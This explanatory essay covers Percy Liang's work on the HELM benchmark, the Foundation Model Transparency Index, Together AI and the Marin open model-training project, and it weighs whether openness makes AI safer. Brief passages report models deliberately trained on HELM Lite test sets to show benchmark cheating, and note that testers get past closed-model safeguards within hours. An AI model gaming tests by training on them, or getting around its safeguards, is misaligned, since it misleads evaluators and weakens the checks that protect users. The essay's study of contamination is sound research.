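The team planned to keep updating HELM, and it grew. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) used a version with 37 models, and the next release added seven. HELM ranked them by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the scenarios. This single number is convenient but hides the trade-offs that HELM was designed to show. By 2025 HELM also had a lighter version, HELM Lite, with ten scenarios that include medical questions, legal reasoning,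 translation and mathematics.

HELM draws on public datasets, and its team published every prompt and every answer, so anyone can train a model on the test, by accident or on purpose. The SQuAD organizers, by contrast, kept their test questions secret. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrated the problem with "cheating" models deliberately trained on the test sets of all ten HELM Lite scenarios. Liang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that they did not know how much test material the models they evaluated had already seen.

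Lee also led an adaptation of HELM for models that generate images. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists it among the results of the AI2050 fellowship Liang received in 2022. The goals of the fellowship project are to find better ways of measuring foundation models, explain how their abilities emerge during training, build more reliable ones, and study how the design of the models affects who holds power over them.

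### Scoring the companies

HELM could test a model's behavior, but only the model's developer could disclose what had gone into building it. In October 2023, Bommasani led the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measured how much companies disclosed. Liang was a coauthor. The 2025 edition had four equal lead authors: Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and Bommasani.

A company can earn one point for each of 100 indicators, which cover the resources used to build its main model, the model itself, and the model's use after release. One 2025 indicator, for example, asks for the five largest sources of any data that the company licensed. Each indicator comes with an example and notes on what counts as sufficient disclosure. The researchers score the available information and give the company a chance to respond before they publish. Companies earn points for disclosure, not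 good conduct, so one that reports large carbon emissions gets the same credit as one that reports small ones.

Bommasani hoped that seeing themselves beside their competitors would motivate companies to improve, as he said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. At first they seemed to:

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
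|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | researchers collected public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers collected the rest | 41 | 95 |

The three averages measure different things. In 2024, companies could disclose new information in their reports to the index, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the 2024 average without them would have been about 41, not far above the 2023 figure. The index was getting companies to disclose more, as intended, but they had not become much more open on their own.

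The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. The researchers rewrote the indicators and made several stricter. They also added four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average is about 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent.

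This leaves the index open to the objection that it partly measures a company's willingness to engage with the index. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's effort considerably affects its score. They treat that as a finding and argue that transparency depends on how much a company cares about it, because little else pushes the company to be transparent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the changed criteria, but its title states the decline with more certainty than a comparison of averages supports.

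Individual companies provide better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and stricter indicators are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since IBM's score rose to 95 under the same ones. The scores of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba also show that a company can let people download a model and still disclose little about how it made it. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders still can't settle the question HELM raised in 2022.

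### Who decides on a release

In 2022 the leading developers had very different policies on access to their models. Google and DeepMind shared little, OpenAI allowed limited use, and Meta had just released a large model openly. Liang helped write a blog post that called for community norms on such releases. He told Potts that he was less concerned about any single decision than about each company deciding alone when the results affected everyone. He compared this to countries setting climate policy without consulting one another. Liang also wanted the norms to guarantee researchers access to the models.

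OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs soon published joint guidelines on preventing misuse and making models safer. Liang questioned their representatives in a public online discussion and afterward thought the document was well-intentioned but lacked detail. He wanted commitments that others could check, such as a rule that a company cannot deploy a model until it passes safety standards, or targets with dates, like national pledges on carbon emissions. But he also saw that if ten tests decided whether a model was safe, companies would work on those ten, and the model would still have many risks that none of them covered.

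In June 2022, Liang and the Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich organized a public statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. The YouTube creator Yannic Kilcher had trained this language model on posts from an online message board notorious for hate speech, then let it post there. The founding report had already distinguished research on a model from its deployment, which exposes other people to it and so calls for much stricter testing. But no institution was responsible for enforcing that distinction, so the signatories could only object after the fact.

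## Together AI, Marin and the case for openness

In 2022, while Liang was urging companies to agree on how they released models, he co-founded Together AI, a company that depended on those releases. His co-founders were the entrepreneur Vipul Ved Prakash, the computer scientist Ce Zhang, and Chris Ré, the Stanford colleague with whom he had discussed training a GPT-3. Together AI rents out computing power and charges customers to run or adapt open models. In February 2025 it raised $305 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion.

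In 2023 the company also joined several research groups in releasing RedPajama, a free dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta had described the training data for its LLaMA model but hadn't published it, and RedPajama was an attempt to rebuild that data from the description.

Liang argues for open models and has a stake in a company that earns money when people use them. He doesn't hide this. Air Street Press introduced him as Together AI's co-founder when it interviewed him about openness in 2024, and he named RedPajama among his examples of truly open work. He also asks for more openness than the business needs. Together AI can sell access to any model whose weights it can download, but Liang says that weights alone are not enough.

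Liang's other company, Simile AI, simulates human behavior. He founded it with Joon Sung Park and Michael Bernstein, and it grew out of their research on generative agents, characters whose actions a language model chooses. In 2023 Park, then a Stanford doctoral student, worked with Liang, Bernstein and others to put 25 of these agents in a small virtual town. The software planned each agent's day using a written log of its experiences. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents passed the invitation around, and five of the twelve invited came. In a later study, the group built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 real people. On a standard social survey, the agents matched the people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

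### What "open" means

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it. Liang's examples are Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Mixtral. He calls a model open source only if its developer also gives full information about the data and code. Without the data, outsiders can't check for leaked test questions, a problem HELM had faced. When they train the model further, it may also lose old skills that training on the original data again would have preserved.

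By this standard, open-source models are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of the term is the best known.

Open development includes publishing work in progress. An open-source release can leave out failed attempts even if it contains everything needed to rebuild the final model. Liang and David Hall, a research engineer at Stanford, started Marin in 2024 to publish those attempts too, and announced it in May 2025. Marin shows experiments as they happen, whereas CodaLab had let researchers share them once they were finished.

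Each experiment starts as an issue, a public discussion page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a researcher explains what to try and why. The researcher then writes the experiment as code and submits it for public review. Anyone can follow the measurements live while the experiment runs.

The first goal was to match Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. Google donated the computing power on its AI chips, called TPUs. Marin 8B trained on more than 12 trillion tokens and equaled or beat Meta's model on 16 of 19 tests, according to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. The team changed the data and the hardware partway through. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, report that interrupted training could still resume with results identical to the last bit.

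### Rescuing the 32B model

The public could see the problems the team had in training its next model, which had 32 billion parameters. The team mostly reused the 8B recipe and tracked the run under issue 1295. The loss, or prediction error, fell as expected but repeatedly rose for short periods. Observers disagreed about how serious this was, and some told the team that the model was doomed.

The jumps tended to follow unusually large changes to the weights, so the team limited the size of those changes. It later skipped the most extreme changes altogether, at the suggestion of Luca Soldaini, who works on the rival OLMo models. These measures made the jumps less severe but didn't stop them. After 80,000 steps and 2.7 trillion tokens, the jumps had become unavoidable.

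Marin's retrospective on the run describes three attempts to save it, each with its own public issue:

- **Issue 1390:** The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, might have been working from bad records of past updates. The team rebuilt the records. Training was stable for a few thousand steps, and then the jumps returned.
- **Issue 1380:** A different optimizer might cope better. The team tried a newer one called Muon, but the loss eventually began to climb.
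- **Issue 1395:** The fault might lie in the model's design. The team changed the attention layers, where the model scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one.

The third attempt, adding a technique called QK-Norm, worked. The model computes an attention score by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. If those numbers grow too large during training, the scores become extreme and the model becomes unstable, so QK-Norm rescales both lists before multiplying them. The team restarted with QK-Norm from the weights at step 80,000. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the jumps disappeared for the next 80,000 steps.

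The evidence for this explanation is good, considering that it comes from a single run. Restarting with rebuilt records had already failed, so the restart alone probably didn't fix the problem. Other labs had also reported that QK-Norm helped. The team had considered using it from the beginning but had "some hubris" after the 8B run went well without it.

Another problem appeared in the last stage of training, when the team added higher-quality data. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest competitor on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because a bundle of math data used in training included the test questions in a different format from the one the team used for scoring. The model had learned that format so well that it did poorly on the standard one. The team had changed its software to drop the file containing the questions, but an old copy was still stored on its machines.

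The order of the data was also at fault. To avoid storing a huge shuffled list, the software calculated which block of data to read at each position *x*:

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

Here *N* is the number of blocks. If *a* and *N* share no common factor, the formula reaches every block exactly once. But it always moves forward by the same distance, *a*, so with *a* = 1 it doesn't shuffle at all, and with any small *a* the model reads long stretches of similar text.

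The team replaced the formula and the math data and repeated the last stage. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1 percent, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 29.3 to 42.7. Because several things changed at once, the scores don't show how much each contributed. Across 19 tests, the final model averaged 65.2 percent, compared with 63.2 for OLMo 2 32B, previously the best open-source model of its kind, and 68.1 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B.

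The leaked test is a good argument for publishing data. Liang told Air Street Press about a paper he co-wrote on 30 language models, only nine of which came with enough information to judge whether leaked test questions had affected their scores. Marin made the same kind of mistake it was set up to expose, but outsiders could check what had happened.

### Forecasting with Delphi

Hall was the only person working full-time on Marin during the 32B run, and the run showed that one person was not enough. In 2025 the project joined Open Athena, a nonprofit founded the year before by David Siegel, Jeff Hammerbacher, Mike Abbott and Jared Crooks to give academic researchers access to advanced AI. Open Athena now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, and the team has grown from one to ten. The nonprofit also works on other sciences, and Open Athena (2026) announced a partnership in September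 with the British research agency ARIA to build models and datasets with scientists in fields such as climate and plant genetics.

With more staff, Marin tried to make large runs predictable. Its method was a scaling law, a curve fitted to small runs and extended to larger ones. A common form is:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*L* is the loss and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *E* is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and *A* and *α* set how quickly the rest shrinks as *C* grows. Researchers estimate *E*, *A* and *α* from the small runs.

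Delphi, published in May 2026, is a set of models that Marin trained to fit and test such a law. The smallest used 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and the largest used 10²³. Before training the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, the team published a forecast of its final loss. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss and used 300 times less computing than the run.

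Publishing the forecast first matters because a team can otherwise fit its theory to the result. However, 0.2 percent is a little less impressive than it sounds, since loss changes slowly even when computing power increases greatly. Loss is also only indirectly related to what users care about, so the team needs a second calculation to estimate a mathematics or programming score from it.

Marin repeated the exercise with a 129-billion-parameter model of a different design. It published a predicted loss of 2.252, and the model's actual loss was lower, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), which reposted Liang's announcement. "We want to know it'll be good before we even start training," Liang wrote.

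### The 535B run

In August 2026 Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, donated the computing power. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the run as the largest open, live training run in history.

The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 48 layers, each containing 384 small networks called experts. A router selects eight of them for each token, and two more experts process every token. The model therefore uses about 23 billion parameters per token, or 4 percent of its total. It can store far more than a 23-billion-parameter model while using a similar amount of computation per token. To reduce computation further, three out of every four layers use only the previous 2,048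 tokens, while the fourth can use the whole text.

A rule of thumb for the arithmetic in a training run is six operations for each active parameter and each token. It gives these approximate totals:

| Model | Parameters, billions | Active per token, billions | Training tokens, trillions | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 6 × 10²³ |
| Marin 32B | 32 | 32 | 6.4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
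| Largest Delphi model | 25 | 25 | 0.6 | 10²³ |
| 129B model | 129 | 16 | 1 | 10²³ |
| Snowball | 67 | 2 | 10 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 535B model | 535 | 23 | 18 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The new model has almost 17 times as many parameters as Marin 32B but needed only about twice the arithmetic. The team expected to get more from each operation. Hall reports that the 129B model's recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's in theory and 3.6 times as efficient on the chips the team used.

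The team had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips from July 15 and wanted the best model it could get by December. In *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) explains how these constraints shaped the design. Every week the engineers asked whether another week of tuning would help more than another week of training. They also stayed close to the design of their two previous mixture-of-experts models, which had trained without any jumps in loss. Dial reasoned that a model meant to approach the best ones is still useful if it falls a little short, while a failed run is worth almost nothing.

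Before the launch, Dial looked for hidden faults by running small tests with slightly too aggressive settings. One test measured updates to the table that turns tokens into numbers. At the normal learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the largest spike was about 6 times the typical size. Raising the rate by 20 percent increased the spike to about 60 times the typical size, and raising it by 40 percent increased it to about 700 times. The normal rate had looked fine but was close to failing, so the team changed how it trained the table.

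*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data, which came from 152 open datasets with 25 trillion tokens before cleaning. Since the GSM8K mistake, the software has removed any document that shares a 13-word sequence with a test. Held sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, then used more than 1,000 small training runs to decide how often to train the model on documents from each group.

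Marin does not host copies of other people's datasets, so anyone repeating the run has to download them from the original sources. If a creator has withdrawn something in the meantime, even a fully documented model may be impossible to rebuild exactly. Held accepts this because it leaves creators in control of their work.

The team again published a forecast, for the model's score on Paloma, a test of how well it predicts text from many sources. They based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena described it as a minimum because the team planned to improve the training along the way, and the team did update the data mix during the run. This makes it a weaker test of the scaling law than Delphi was, because a better score than predicted could come from the improvements or from an error in the forecast.

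In early September Hall wrote that the run was matching predictions and going "almost boringly well". Pretraining, the main stage of learning from text, ended on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens and almost four weeks ahead of the announced date. The result is a base model, which predicts text but needs further training before it can reliably follow instructions or act as an agent. One purpose of the run was to give researchers a large model on which to develop that training.

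### Snowball

Marin had already tried this further training on Snowball, a smaller mixture-of-experts model that it released in October 2026. The team trained more than 100 versions and published how each one related to the others. Fourteen of them led to the final release.

Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The team ranks it level with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model from August 2025. Snowball's average rank across the tests was slightly better, 8.13 against 8.93, but only a difference above 4.14 would have been statistically significant.

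That is a respectable result for ten people, but they are still well behind. Feuer blames part of the gap on a shortage of public data for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Other young labs buy such data privately.

Snowball was also the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. One of them, Harshit Varma of Berkeley, trained versions that were better at using a computer's command line. Before Snowball, outsiders had mostly watched and given advice. Publishing everything makes it possible for a community to build a model together, but that took more than a year to begin in earnest.

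### Does openness make AI safer?

In the 2024 interview, Liang rejected a trade-off between openness and safety, saying that "openness is essential for safety". Part of his argument is that researchers need access to a model's internals to study it, and that Meta's Llama had made possible safety research that might not otherwise have happened. The need for access is the easiest part to support. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that people who study the inner workings of models are among the heaviest users of OLMo.

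Liang also argued that outsiders can audit open models, and compared them to Linux, whose public code has helped make it secure. The comparison suits open source better than open weights, since a reader cannot tell from billions of parameters what went into them. It also does not hold once somebody finds a flaw, because a Linux user normally wants the repaired version, while someone planning an attack would want to keep the dangerous version of a model, and its developer cannot take back the copies.

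The last benefit Liang named was that openness spreads power, because many more people can build on a model and run it themselves. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline, which James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, cites as a warning about relying on a few companies. People who had downloaded an open model could have kept using it.

Liang said there was little compelling evidence that open models added much risk of misuse beyond what existing technology already allowed. He also pointed out that testers routinely got past the safeguards on closed models within hours. Closed models are therefore not secure, but they may still be less risky than open ones, because a company can watch for abuse, block accounts and repair safeguards only while the model runs on computers it controls.

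The question became urgent in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organized a letter defending open weights, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and later OpenAI. The signatories argued, much as Liang has, that closed models can also fail or be compromised by attackers, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

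Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive set out a different position in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he worried about people using powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and about authoritarian governments building the most powerful ones. According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

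Liang and Amodei disagree less than they appear to. Liang's claim was about the models of 2024, and he said that researchers should keep monitoring the risk because it could change. Mozilla estimates that open models now match the abilities of closed ones after about four months. If a closed model becomes capable of serious cyberattacks, defenders may have only a few months before anyone can download something similar. Evidence that earlier models did little harm is of little use in assessing that risk.

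Marin adds little risk for now, since an attacker can already download stronger models. But that is true only while Marin is behind those models, and the project is trying to catch up. It also publishes its methods, which could help others train their own models. Marin disclosed on its 32B model's information page that it released the model without safety training or safety tests. That was easier to justify for a base model of that size than it would be for one near the frontier.

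Landay thinks the July debate missed the difference between releasing a model's weights and making the model open. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he says of a model released without its data and code: "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." His view is close to Liang's. The difference matters for safety because releasing only the weights creates most of the risk of misuse but gives outsiders only part of the benefit of auditing, much of which depends on the data and code.

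### Who will pay

Marin has relied on gifts of chips from Google, salaries from Open Athena and computing power from the Huang Foundation. Hall says the foundation's grant supports the project's computing for the coming year. Larger models will need more computing power. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* estimates that to lead the world in open models, the United States would need to invest in several clusters, each with at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

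In April 2026, after a conversation with Liang, Lambert concluded that companies would eventually have to form a consortium to share the cost of training open models. The consortium is Lambert's idea, not Liang's. Lambert expects the cost of training a competitive model to rise from millions of dollars to billions. He expects the companies that can afford this to make more money by keeping their best models to themselves and to release mostly small ones, while more businesses come to depend on open models. He thinks many of those businesses would pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost of a shared model in return for early access and some influence over its design.

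Nvidia already supports open models through its Nemotron project because more AI use means more demand for its chips. But Lambert doubts that this support will last forever. Nvidia could end up competing with its biggest customers, lose the profits that pay for the work, or be so successful that it decides to keep its models private.

Lambert says he hates consortia and would normally expect this one to fail, since training a good model takes focus and every member would want something different. The members might also hold back their best ideas from a model that their competitors could use. Lambert supports the consortium because he thinks the alternatives are worse, which explains why companies might want one but not how they would run it.

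Events since April have not settled the matter. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, and that it is by far the strongest American open-weight model so far. Lambert had allowed for such releases in 2026 and expected the retreat to take years. Meta's return also does little for open source, which needs someone to pay for publishing the data and code as well as the weights. In Switzerland, a public consortium took another approach, training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing its weights, data and code.
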